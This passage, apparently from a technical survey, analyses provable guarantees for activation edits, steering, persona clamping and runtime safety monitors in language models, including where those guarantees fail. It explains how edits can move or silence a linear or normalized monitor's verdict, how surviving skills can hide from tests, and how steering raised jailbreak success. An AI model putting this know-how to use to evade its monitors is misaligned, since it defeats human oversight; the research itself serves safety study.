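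| Modular-addition transformer, 8 wide | exact | at least 0.05 | at least 0.002 |
| Softmax transformer with LayerNorm, 2 layers, 64 wide | CROWN | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

The threshold-gate transformer uses piecewise-linear gates instead of softmax, so the exact solver can handle it. Its circuit for skill A consists of one attention head and three MLP neurons. The skill still works if only the heads or only the MLP is switched off.

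The proof for this model covers every token sequence. Checking sequences one by one would take too long, so the solver lets each position hold any weighted average of the token embeddings. This set includes the real tokens, so a proof for the set covers them too. Even so, a one-head version of the unedited model, with a width of 8 and six tokens, took 230 seconds to verify with a small amount of noise. At a width of 12, the solver exceeded its five-minute limit.

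For the softmax transformer, Uddin and colleagues found no separable set of heads and neurons to remove, so their edit blocks attention at selected positions. They then compared each certified radius with an attack that searched for an input on which the claim fails:

| Claim | Proved up to | Attack succeeds at |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A removed | 0.0091 | 0.03 |
| Skill B preserved, one claim | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
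| Skill B preserved, the other claim | 0.0098 | 0.1 |

The true radius lies between the two numbers. CROWN reproduced the exact radii on a toy network. This suggests the software works, but the test doesn't measure how loose its bounds are once softmax is involved.

Replacing one token with its nearest neighbour moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius of 0.0091, so the noise ball around a prompt contains no other prompt. The certificate covers small disturbances to the embeddings, including small extra edits made there, but it does not protect against rewording.

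A removal certificate also does not show whether the output still depends on the forbidden information. To measure this, Uddin and colleagues ran the solver on two copies of the edited network whose inputs differ only in the forbidden part, and bounded the difference between the outputs. On the network with separate skills, the edit reduced this bound from 22 to below 0.001. On the entangled network, it reduced the bound only from 63 to 10, even though removal held everywhere in the region. Another component reading that output could still recover some of what the edit was supposed to hide.

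### Why testing cannot certify removal

The theorem that no finite deterministic black-box test can certify removal rests on a simple construction. Given a finite set of test inputs, choose an interval from $c-w$ to $c+w$ that contains none of their first coordinates. Three neurons can then form a tent inside it:

$$\mathrm{tent}(x)=\beta\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c+w)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c-w)\big].$$

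The tent is zero outside the interval and rises to $\beta w$ at its centre. The network's output for skill A is the sum of its main pathway, the tent and a bias of $-\beta w/2$. The edit removes the main pathway, which leaves

$$g_A(x)=\mathrm{tent}(x)-\beta w/2.$$

With $c=0.55$, $w=0.04$ and $\beta=100$, for example, the output is $-2$ at every multiple of 0.1, so someone testing only those points would conclude that the skill is gone. But the output is $+2$ at $x=0.55$, and the skill survives between 0.53 and 0.57.

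Choosing later tests based on earlier answers doesn't help. Suppose a deterministic tester approves a network from which the edit removed the skill. Adding a steep enough tent between the queried inputs gives a second network that still has the skill but matches the first on every query. The tester gets the same answers from the second network, so it approves that one too.

The theorem does not cover testers that choose inputs at random or methods that inspect the weights. It also assumes that the tent can be made as steep as necessary. A tester who knows that the Lipschitz constant is at most 10 and measures an output of $-0.1$ can conclude that no input within 0.01 of the tested one has a positive output. Enough such tests would amount to a proof, but in the 448 dimensions of the softmax example, even two test values per coordinate would require about $10^{135}$ tests.

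Training alone can produce a network in which an edit passes the tests but the skill survives. Uddin and colleagues trained 80 small networks for each input dimension from two to five and found three such edits, all among the 160 networks with four or five inputs. Each edit had passed tests on a full grid of inputs and 1,000 random inputs, as well as the preservation checks, before the solver found an input on which the skill still worked.

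Two million random points also missed the surviving regions, so with 95% confidence these regions occupy less than about $1.5\times10^{-6}$ of the domain. A thousand random tests would miss a region of that size more than 99.8% of the time. Such a small region may never matter in ordinary use, but an attacker who can inspect the weights could search for it as the solver did.

### Ablation and steering

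Ablation sets chosen neurons to zero, while steering here adds a fixed amount to the neurons' inputs. For networks with one hidden layer, Uddin and colleagues work out exactly how each affects skill B. If B's output doesn't read the ablated neurons, ablation leaves B unchanged on every input. Steering changes B's output by

$$s\,\kappa(x),\qquad \kappa(x)=\sum_{j\text{ active at }x} w_{Bj}\,\hat v_j,$$

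where $s$ is the strength, $\hat v_j$ the amount added to neuron $j$ per unit of strength, and $w_{Bj}$ the weight with which B reads that neuron. The formula holds until a steered neuron switches on or off.

Suppose B reads two active neurons with weights 1 and $-2$, and each unit of strength adds 0.3 to the first and 0.4 to the second. Then B's output changes by $\kappa=0.3-0.8=-0.5$ per unit of strength. If the output starts at 2, a strength of 4 reduces it to zero, provided no neuron switches on or off before then.

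On the toy network with separate skills, steering with the usual difference of average activations reduced B's certified radius from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at strength 4 and to 0.0656 at strength 16. Stronger steering broke the skill. On a transformer, no steering strength removed A while preserving B.

Which neurons an edit targets seems to matter more than whether it steers or ablates them. Steering that pushed down only A's neurons left B's radius unchanged, as ablation did. Ablation is harmless only when the two circuits are separate. In the threshold-gate transformer, it cut B's radius from 0.034 to 0.013. Uddin and colleagues' results therefore don't support their broad conclusion that surgical edits have provably zero collateral effects.

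A stronger edit can also undo a removal. Take three neurons with constant values 1, 2 and 3, which A's output reads with weights 4, $-4$ and 2 and a bias of $-1$. Steering subtracts $s$ from each neuron's input:

| Strength $s$ | Neuron values | Output for A | Skill A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | $+1$ | present |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | $-1$ | removed |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | $+1$ | present |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | $-1$ | removed |

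Raising the edit's strength from 1 to 2 turns off a neuron that was suppressing the skill. A certificate for one strength therefore doesn't extend to higher strengths, and an operator who adjusts the strength during a run needs a proof that covers the whole range.

### Overwhelmed models

Some proofs use the limits on attention and normalization directly. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) defines a fixed string as "overwhelming" a model if the model predicts the same next token no matter what text, up to a given length, comes between that string and a fixed final token.

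The proof bounds the worst-case deviation $W$, the most that any logit can change as the free text varies. The top logit could fall by $W$ while the runner-up rises by $W$, so the next token stays the same if $W$ is less than half the gap between them. With a gap of 5, any $W$ below 2.5 is enough.

To bound $W$, Stambler and colleagues start with the range of possible normalization factors, and from it compute the lowest and highest score each token can have. The free text's share of the attention is then at most

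$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{\sum_{\text{free}}e^{s_j^{\max}}}{\sum_{\text{fixed}}e^{s_i^{\min}}+\sum_{\text{free}}e^{s_j^{\max}}}.$$

If 100 fixed tokens have scores of 0 and 30 free tokens have scores of at most 1, the free tokens can take up to 45% of the attention. With 500 fixed tokens, this falls to 14%. The possible change in the attention output is the sum of three parts: the free tokens' contribution, which is proportional to $\lambda_{\max}$, the variation in the weight left for the fixed tokens, and the effect of normalization on the fixed tokens' values. Stambler and colleagues then add the possible changes through the MLP and the residual connection, and multiply the total by the Lipschitz constant of the output layer.

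The tests used a trained one-layer transformer of width 512 and fixed strings of up to 500 tokens. The free text was limited to reorderings of a passage from *Hamlet* or *The Old Man and the Sea*. The bound generally tightened as the fixed string grew, with sharp drops at around 180 and 350 tokens, and the proof succeeded for some strings. For some combinations of strings, the proof still held as the model generated more tokens, while for others it failed after a few.

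The restriction to reorderings is partly due to an unusual normalization layer, which computes each coordinate's mean and variance across all the tokens in the text. Replacing free tokens therefore changes how the fixed tokens are normalized, but reordering the free tokens does not. If a one-layer model with this layout used ordinary LayerNorm, which normalizes each token separately, the final token's own path through the MLP and the residual connection would be constant for any free text, and the free text could affect the output only through attention.

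With ordinary normalization, the argument could also cover edits of any size at the free positions, because normalization limits the scores and values there. These limits would be looser than those for real tokens, and Stambler and colleagues already consider their bounds too loose to be useful in deeper models.

### How large a model can be certified

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, reached the largest scale. Their method keeps the product of query and key as a polynomial instead of replacing it with straight lines, and it uses the fact that attention weights sum to one. Suppose separate bounds put three weights in $[0.5,0.7]$, $[0.3,0.5]$ and $[0.2,0.4]$. The lower limits sum to one, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the largest. Without the sum constraint, the bounds would allow the first two weights to be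 equal.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method certified that a head's most-attended token stays the same. The last column gives the percentage in which an attack failed to change that token, so no method could certify a higher percentage.

| Model and layer | Zhang and colleagues | CROWN | Intervals | Attack found no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
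| GPT-2 small, second layer | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% |

Each input coordinate could change by up to 0.001 for GPT-2 small and up to 0.0005 for GPT-2 medium. One example took about 45 minutes on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters.

First-layer certificates can already add to an interpretation of a real model. Earlier research had classified two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small as detectors of repeated names. Zhang and colleagues' results support that classification but show that the heads differ in robustness. For changes of up to 0.0005, they could certify that one head's main target was stable on all 60 test prompts, but they could certify the other's on only one.

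They also report certificates for GPT-2 small's next-token prediction under changes of up to 0.002 per coordinate. In 45 of 50 cases, the predicted token stayed ahead of the rest of the 20 most likely tokens, and in 20 cases it stayed ahead of the rest of the vocabulary. If these were strict proofs, they would be by far the largest for a complete language model.

These certificates are not quite proofs, because beyond the first layer the method approximates the network by a linear function and needs an upper bound on the error. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the error from 30 sampled points and multiply it by a safety factor. They call the results sound because a strict formula exists and gives larger values than the estimate, but this doesn't show that the estimate is large enough to cover the true error. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 checks, which is good evidence that the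 estimates are reasonable. On a small test transformer, the strict formula gave errors at least 75 times larger, so using it for GPT-2 would probably leave few certificates, if any.

Ataei's bounds for GPT-2 small are strict and cover heads in every layer, but only one head at a time. They assume the disturbance acts on the normalized vectors that enter the head. For disturbances of up to 0.2% of each vector's length, the bound on the head's output was always within 10% of the output's true range. At 1%, it was that accurate in only 37% of cases. Ataei's method was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN, but with a varying query and 13 tokens of context, a typical calculation took more than six minutes.

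As of late 2026, the largest complete language model with a strict and useful proof about its next token seems to be Stambler and colleagues' one-layer transformer. Andric's result for the much larger TinyLlama depends on assumptions that nobody has proved for that model.

Probabilistic guarantees can cover larger models because they require only the model's answers. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once enough characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this, found that some attacks still succeeded, and revised the assumption to allow a small success rate. The new certificate gives a probability that the defence works against a particular type of attack, but doesn't prove that every prompt in a region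 will fail as an attack.

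## Guarantees for runtime monitors and automatic corrections

Strict proofs about a complete language model's next token currently exist only for transformers with at most one layer. Guarantees about monitors are much easier to prove. Many monitors compute a single dot product, and one line of algebra gives an exact guarantee for those, whatever the model's size.

### The margin of a linear monitor

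Take a monitor that computes $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$ from the residual stream at one layer and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. An edit $\delta$ at that layer changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$, which is at most $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$ in size. The verdict therefore stays the same for every edit with

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{|s(x)-\tau|}{\|w\|}.$$

If $\|w\|=0.5$ and the score is 3 below the threshold, no edit shorter than 6 can trigger the alarm. This bound is exact, because an edit of length 6 along $w$ brings the score to the threshold. Most edits of that length raise the score by much less. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $w$, so a random edit would need a length of around 384. If the monitor scores the average of 200 states, an edit along $w$ at one position needs a length of 1,200, but the same edit added at all 200 positions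 needs a length of only 6.

The margin does not measure whether the verdict is correct. A monitor that confidently misclassifies a harmful request has a large certified radius for that wrong verdict.

The guarantee shrinks quickly when the edit happens at an earlier layer. If the layers in between can stretch a change by a factor of $L$, the radius becomes $|s(x)-\tau|/(L\|w\|)$. An amplification of 10, roughly what Andric measured over six blocks of TinyLlama, reduces a radius of 6 to 0.6. With the constant of 21 per layer from the earlier attention example, four layers reduce the same radius to about $3\times10^{-5}$.

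At positions the operator did not edit, an edit of any size moves the monitored state by at most $2\sum M_b$, where the branch bounds $M_b$ are summed over the branches between the edit and the monitor. The verdict therefore can't change if the margin exceeds $2\|w\|\sum M_b$. We can tighten this bound by counting only what each branch writes along $w$. In the earlier example, 32 heads could together write a vector of length 4,096. If each head stretches vectors by at most 0.01 along the monitored direction, their combined output along it and the change in the score are both at most 41. This is a hundred times tighter than the general bound, but it still exceeds the example's margin of 3, so it doesn't guarantee that the verdict stays the same.

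### Monitors that read normalized activations

Many of these numbers change if the monitor normalizes the state first. With RMSNorm (and the gains absorbed into $w$), the score is

$$s(x)=\sqrt d\,\|w\|\cos\varphi+b,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $x$ and $w$. For $d=4096$, $\|w\|=0.5$ and $b=-8$, every score lies between $-40$ and 24. A threshold of 30 would never produce an alarm, for any prompt or edit.

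The margin is now an angle. With a threshold of 0, the alarm starts where $\cos\varphi=0.25$, at about 75.5 degrees. A state at 90 degrees is 14.5 degrees away, and an edit must have length at least $\|x\|\sin14.5^\circ$ to turn it that far. This minimum is 25 for a state of length 100 and 250 for a state of length 1,000.

Some edits that leave a raw monitor's score unchanged will change a normalized one. Suppose a state $x$ of length 100 is at 60 degrees to $w$, which gives a normalized score of 8 and raises an alarm. An operator then steers for an unrelated trait by adding a vector of length 200, perpendicular to both $x$ and $w$. A raw score would not change. The normalized score falls to about $-0.8$, because the component along $w$ is now a smaller share of a longer vector, and the alarm stops. As steering gets stronger, the score tends to $\sqrt d\,w\cdot\hat v+b$, which depends on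 the steering direction $\hat v$ but not on the prompt. Anyone using a normalized monitor with steering should therefore recalibrate the threshold with the steering switched on.

### The smallest correction

A monitor can also trigger an edit instead of an alarm. Suppose the score is above the threshold by $m=s(x)-\tau$. Since an edit $\theta$ changes the score by at most $\|w\|\,\|\theta\|$, any successful correction has length at least $m/\|w\|$. The edit

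$$\theta^*=-\frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

has exactly this length and brings the score to $\tau$, so it is the smallest one. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, derive this formula for probes that apply an increasing function to the dot product, and for a permitted range with two ends. For example, a probe that reports an 88% probability of toxicity has a raw score of 2. Bringing the probability down to 1% means lowering the raw score to $-4.6$, which takes an edit of length 13.2 when $\|w\|=0.5$.

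The theorem guarantees the probe's score at that layer and position, immediately after the edit. The next layer computes a new state from the corrected one, and that state may again score outside the range on that layer's probe. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore apply the correction at every layer after the eighth. Each correction is the smallest possible for its layer, but the total correction may not be.

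The smallest correction also leaves the state exactly on the boundary, where its certified radius is zero. An operator who wants the corrected verdict to hold under later disturbances has to target a score below $\tau$. With $\|w\|=0.5$, a target of $\tau-1$ gives a radius of 2.

The paper's Lemma C.1 extends the guarantee to the generated text only if the probe equals the true attribute of the model's output at every point of the activation space. This almost certainly fails in a pre-norm model. Along about half of all directions $v$, as the edit $\alpha v$ grows, the toxicity probability from a logistic probe tends to 1, while the model's next-token distribution tends to a limit that does not depend on the prompt. For the probe to be correct, the output along all of these directions would have to be about as toxic as text can be, but much of it would be repeated or unrelated words.

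The experiments used Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Probe scores landed in the requested range for every model and task, as the theorem guarantees. The generated text matched the requests less closely. Lowering the permitted toxicity or negativity reliably produced fewer toxic or negative continuations, but even the most extreme settings didn't eliminate them. Switching the output from English to Spanish worked best. On text like the probes' training data, an outside classifier gave Gemma's output an average probability of 0.913 of being Spanish. This fell to 0.607 for European Parliament proceedings and 0.287 for prompts containing code, while Llama and Mistral stayed at 0.889 or higher. Gemma often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese, which could still score in the requested range because the probes were trained only to separate English from Spanish.

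### Clamping along a persona direction

*The Assistant Axis* uses the same smallest correction for its clamp, but enforces a minimum instead of a maximum. For a unit vector $v$, when the component $v\cdot x$ is below $\tau$, the clamping formula adds an edit of length $\tau-v\cdot x$ along $v$ to raise it to $\tau$. After the edit, the component is at least $\tau$ at each clamped layer and position, for any prompt.

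To set $\tau$, the researchers collected 912,000 responses, in which the models acted either as the default assistant or as some other character, and tried several percentiles of the component along $v$. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and capability, and it was close to the average for ordinary assistant responses. Clamping a single layer did little, so they clamped several adjacent layers at once.

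The clamp prevents harmful behaviour only if that behaviour depends on leaving the assistant's usual range along this one direction. The paper itself states that a single linear direction is probably a flawed description of the persona. The threshold also depends on the data used to calibrate it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages. If a language's ordinary assistant state lies below the English threshold, the clamp will edit harmless answers in that language, and if it lies far above, the model can drift a long way before the clamp acts. In both cases the inequality $v\cdot x\ge\tau$ still holds exactly, but $\tau$ no longer marks the edge of normal behaviour.

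### Feedback across layers

Ordinary steering adds the same vector however well it is working. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers as successive time steps and adjust the vector at each one. Their error $e_k$ is the difference at layer $k$ between the average activations on two datasets, for instance non-toxic and toxic text. The edit is

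$$u_k=K_p\,e_k+K_i\sum_{j<k}e_j+K_d\,(e_k-e_{k-1}).$$

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error. Engineers call this a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative).

A one-dimensional version shows why the accumulated term matters. Suppose each layer passes the remaining error on unchanged and adds a disturbance of 1, so $e_{k+1}=e_k-u_k+1$. With an edit of $u_k=0.5\,e_k$, the error settles where $e=0.5\,e+1$, at 2. It can't settle at zero, because the edit would then be zero and nothing would cancel the disturbance. If we add $0.1$ times the sum of past errors to the edit, the sum settles at 10, where the added term cancels the disturbance by itself and the error can stay at zero.

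Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in many dimensions, the integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that edits can reproduce through the next layer. The proof assumes that the layers' average derivatives stay bounded and that the gains are small enough for the loop to be stable.

A more important assumption is that the dataset average represents each individual prompt. The method computes its vectors once from training data and adds them to every prompt, without using feedback from the current prompt. Two prompts with errors of $10$ and $-10$ have an average error of zero, which would count as success under the theorem.

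Even so, the method cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama3-8B. A purely proportional method reached 0.68% and 1.21%, so most of the reduction didn't need the extra terms. The remaining differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The same controller also made jailbreaks succeed more often by steering models away from refusal, and a proof that the error converges applies equally to a harmful target.

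### Feedback along the generated text

CLABS, the controller in *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), uses feedback from the current response to set the probability of steering each token. At each token, it measures how many standard deviations alignment with the target behaviour is from its typical value. The probability of steering rises with the current shortfall in alignment and with a running average of recent shortfalls. An overall budget fixes how many tokens CLABS may steer on average.

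Their stability theorem assumes that alignment responds linearly:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\phi\,\hat s_t+(1-\phi)\,s_0+g\,m_t+\text{noise}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the level without steering, $m_t$ is 1 if the controller steers token $t$ and 0 otherwise, $g$ is the effect of steering one token, and $\phi$ is how much alignment carries over from one token to the next. Under this assumption, suitable gains make the average shortfall converge to a fixed value, which is usually not zero. For example, with $\phi=0.6$, $g=0.5$, a target one unit above $s_0$, a base probability of 0.2 and a gain of 0.4 on the current shortfall, the shortfall settles at 0.5. Adding a gain of 0.4 on the running average lowers it to 0.375.

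Eshraghi and colleagues state that this isn't a worst-case guarantee for real decoding. The analysis also requires the steering probability to stay strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes the responses that have drifted furthest. With the same numbers, steering every token raises the average by only $g/(1-\phi)=1.25$, so if the unsteered level is 4 below the target, the controller steers every token and still falls 2.75 short. In tests on two models, CLABS and a simpler variant changed behaviour more than other methods with the same budget, especially when the budget was small.

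### Leaving benign activations alone

A correction that fires on harmless requests makes a model less useful. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by making the edit a linear function of the state, $x\leftarrow x+\lambda\Delta x$. They want $\Delta x=0$ for benign prompts and $\Delta x$ close to a fixed refusal vector for malicious ones.

Sheng and colleagues get the first property by setting $\Delta=\tilde\Delta P$, where $P$ keeps only the part of a state that is perpendicular to all sampled benign states. $\Delta$ then maps every benign sample, and any weighted sum of them, to exactly zero. But once the samples span all $d$ dimensions, no direction is perpendicular to all of them, so $\Delta$ must be zero. They therefore relax the condition by ranking directions by how strongly the benign states vary along them and treating the weakest 60% (about 2,458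 directions in a model with 4,096 coordinates) as if benign states had no component along them.

This turns an exact guarantee into an approximate one. The edit to a benign state has length at most $\lambda\,\|\Delta\|\,\|Px\|$, where $Px$ is the state's component in the retained directions. With $\lambda=0.5$, $\|\Delta\|=3$ and $\|Px\|=2$, the bound is 3. If the sample lacks some kind of benign prompt, the only advance limit on $\|Px\|$ for that kind is the length of the state itself. The guarantee therefore depends on new benign prompts resembling the sampled ones.

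The table gives the percentage of jailbreak prompts that each model refused, averaged over seven attacks, followed by its average score on four utility benchmarks.

| Model | No steering | Refusal vector always added | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 / 67.1 | 100 / 29.1 | 91.9 / 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 / 77.6 | 100 / 19.7 | 97.3 / 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 / 63.8 | 99.4 / 2.4 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

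The proof concerns only the utility results in this table. On malicious prompts, $\Delta$ comes from a regression fitted to examples, and nothing guarantees that a new attack will produce the refusal vector. Llama refused only 63% of attacks that hide the request in a cipher. Still, the comparison supports limiting what an edit does to benign states. CAST, which adds a refusal vector whenever a similarity score crosses a threshold, scored 0% on both mathematics benchmarks with all three models. Sheng and colleagues think it misclassified the problems as malicious prompts.

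### Monitoring in control engineering

Engineers who monitor vehicles or satellites can sometimes prove that an alarm will come in time. They often use a barrier function $B$, which is nonnegative on all starting states and negative on all unsafe ones. They prove that the system's motion can never take $B$ from nonnegative to negative, so the system never becomes unsafe.

Checking the condition over all states takes a lot of computation, so *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks it during operation. At each observation, the monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a short time and verifies the barrier conditions throughout that region. Suppose a vehicle needs 2 seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds. If the monitor checks all states reachable in the next 2.2 seconds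 and finishes each check within 0.1 seconds, the paper's theorem guarantees an alarm at least 2 seconds before the vehicle could leave the region where the certificate holds.

| What the proof needs | Vehicle or satellite | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states | the designer defines them, for example as positions too close to an obstacle | nobody can define them; people label finished responses |
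| A region containing all states reachable soon | small, because motion is continuous | very large after a few tokens |
| A fail-safe | braking or a backup controller | stopping generation |

The missing definition of unsafe states is the more serious gap. A model's dynamics are in one respect better known than a vehicle's, because the operator has the weights and can compute the exact next state for any given token. But with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000 possible next states and about 16 billion possible states after two tokens. A single token can also change a model's state a great deal, whereas a vehicle moves only a short distance in 0.1 seconds. User messages and results from external tools add inputs that the operator can't predict.

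Fail-safes are easier to provide for language models than for moving vehicles, because generation can pause for as long as a check takes. Stopping a chat response also does little harm, but a model that acts through tools has to be stopped before it acts.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, apply barrier functions to language models by learning the barrier and approximating the dynamics. They train a small network to separate the hidden states of safe and unsafe responses, labeling every token of an unsafe response as unsafe, even in a harmless opening sentence. They approximate the dynamics by the difference between the last two states and assume that the controller can set the next state freely. They then compute the correction from the barrier's slope at the current state. This slope is the same everywhere for a linear barrier, but it varies for a curved one, so a large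 correction can fail to reach the safe side. The method substantially reduced the success of ten kinds of attack across four model families. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only if the learned barrier captures the intended safety property.

Certificates can also fail in control engineering, when the real environment differs from the model used in the proof. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tests for this during operation. In its example, a robot climbs a hill, and the certificate is valid if the robot slips backwards on at most a quarter of its steps. The monitor starts with one unit of play money, bets on slips, and raises an alarm if the money reaches 20. With one choice of stake, each slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and each forward step by 0.875. At a slip rate of one quarter,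 the expected factor is 1, so the monitor can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever raises an alarm is then at most 5%. If the robot actually slips on half its steps, the alarm typically comes after about 32 steps.

The theorem limits false alarms, but how quickly the monitor detects a real failure must be measured. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use similar bets without knowing the dynamics. They stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction that the system is about to become unsafe. Combined with a preset intervention, their monitors reduced unsafe runs of a robot policy that takes images and language as input, and added 0.43 milliseconds per step.

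Tests of this kind seem easier to transfer to language models than the lookahead proof. An operator could test, with a controlled false-alarm rate, whether a monitor's score tends to rise as a response gets longer. But to conclude anything about safety, the operator would still need a function that is provably high on every unsafe state.

### The score as a proxy

All the proofs about language models in this section concern a score, a direction or an average, but the operator cares about what the model does, and the two can be only loosely connected. *The Assistant Axis* reports an experiment in which models played 275 roles and responded to harmful questions. Their position along the assistant direction had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.52 with their rate of harmful answers. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models gave more harmful answers as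 the demon.

The clamping results show more clearly that enforcing a bound on the score does not guarantee harmless behavior. Even the best setting left about 40% of the harmful responses to persona jailbreaks. Clamping applied to every token, so these remaining responses all satisfied $v\cdot x\ge\tau$ at every clamped layer. The score is likely to be an even worse proxy for behavior when someone deliberately tries to evade the monitor, because the monitor's training data may contain nothing similar.

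Defenders of these methods can reply that a guaranteed score still limits known failures. States at the assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers, and persona jailbreaks, which succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without clamping, work largely by moving the model away from that end. Unlike testing on a finite set of prompts, clamping guarantees that this movement can't happen at the clamped layers for any prompt, even if a faulty controller steers in the wrong direction at an earlier layer.

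This reply seems right for failures that require a low score. Operators can estimate how many failures require one by counting the harmful responses that still occur with the correction switched on.

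## From a bounded edit to the text the model writes

The guarantees for monitors cover only the monitor's score. Limits on the later layers restrict how far an edit can move the final residual stream, and therefore the logits. A short calculation turns a limit on the logits into a limit on the text, but this second limit weakens as the text gets longer.

### From logits to probabilities

Suppose an edit moves every logit by at most $D$. Token $t$ has probability $p_t=e^{z_t}/\sum_w e^{z_w}$. The edit multiplies the numerator by a factor between $e^{-D}$ and $e^{D}$, and the denominator by another factor in the same range, so the new probability $p_t'$ satisfies

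$$e^{-2D}\,p_t\le p_t'\le e^{2D}\,p_t.$$

With $D=0.5$ the factor is about 2.7, so a token with a probability of one in a million stays below three in a million. The same bound holds for the total probability of any set of tokens, since their probabilities add. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ divides all logits by $\tau$, so $D/\tau$ replaces $D$. At a temperature of 0.2, $D=0.5$ allows a factor of about 148.

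A bound of $D=0.5$ is hard to prove. With $d=4096$ and output rows of length 1, it requires the final stream to turn by no more than 0.45 degrees. For a stream of length 200, that is a movement of about 1.6, whereas the branch bounds in the earlier example allowed 100. Gemma 2's logit cap holds for every edit, but it only gives $D=60$ and a factor of about $10^{52}$.

### From one token to a whole response

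The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If the limit $D$ holds at every step and for every preceding text, an edit changes the probability of any particular text of $T$ tokens by a factor of at most $e^{2DT}$. For $D=0.01$ and $T=500$, the maximum factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

That factor is the most an edit can raise the probability of a single text, and only extremely unlikely texts come near it. A token with a probability of 90% can become at most 11% more likely. A behaviour such as "gives dangerous advice" consists of many texts, and an edit can't raise all of their probabilities by the full factor, because the probabilities at each step still sum to one.

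To make this precise, we follow the logarithm of the factor along a text that the edited model writes. At each step it grows by at most $D^2/2$ on average, with a standard deviation of at most $D$. Over $T$ tokens, the average is at most $TD^2/2$ and the standard deviation at most $D\sqrt T$, which are 0.025 and 0.22 in the example. A factor of 22,000 corresponds to a logarithm of 10, about 45 standard deviations from the average. This gives much tighter limits on behaviours. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any behaviour's probability to $D\sqrt T/2$, which is 11 percentage points here. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality implies that a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses stays below four in a million.

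For responses of 500 tokens:

| $D$ | Largest factor for one text | Largest change in any behaviour's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.7 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 11 percentage points |
| 0.05 | $5\times10^{21}$ | 56 percentage points |
| 0.5 | $10^{217}$ | no limit |

So $D=0.5$ is a useful limit for one token but not for a page of text. Even $D=0.01$ gives no limit for an agent that writes 50,000 tokens, and that value already requires the final state to turn by less than 0.01 degrees. For a large model and an edit of practical size, the strict proofs described earlier give limits far looser than this.

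### Near-ties

These bounds assume that the model samples its tokens at random. If it always takes the likeliest token, a tiny change in the logits can change which token it picks. With top logits of 5.000 and 4.999, lowering the first and raising the second by 0.0006 reverses their order, although the two probabilities hardly change. The choice is guaranteed to stay the same only at steps where the top two logits differ by more than $2D$. If $D=0.01$ and one step in 200 has a gap smaller than 0.02, a 500-token response has about a 92% chance of containing at least one such step.

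After the first changed token, the two runs process different texts. Every later query, key and value can differ, and $D$ no longer limits by how much. The change is often harmless, as when "Certainly" replaces "Of course", but the tie could also be between "can" and "can't". The same feedback occurs under random sampling, and the bounds above include it because they compare the probabilities of complete texts.

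### How an edit persists

An edit at one layer changes the keys and values that all later layers store for that position, and these stay in the cache for the rest of the conversation. If an operator steers for 100 tokens and then switches the edit off, the next token still attends to 100 positions of altered keys and values. The server can remove these by recomputing the cache without the edit, but the words the model wrote while steered remain in the text and continue to influence the model like any other context.

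Belitsky and colleagues describe how ordinary steering spreads upwards through the layers and forwards to later tokens, and argue that small changes can compound until the text deteriorates. Their own method edits the key-value cache once. The edited entries never pass through the network again, but they still affect the whole answer. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. They say the method eliminates amplification, but this is true only of the edited entries. Each new token reads those entries and stores keys and values that depend on them, so the effect could still grow.

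Persistence has measurable drawbacks over long conversations. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts through 20 turns, with follow-up questions that made sense only in context. They set each method's steering strength using the first reply and kept the cache throughout. The table gives the percentage of replies that a judge model rated both on-concept and fluent.

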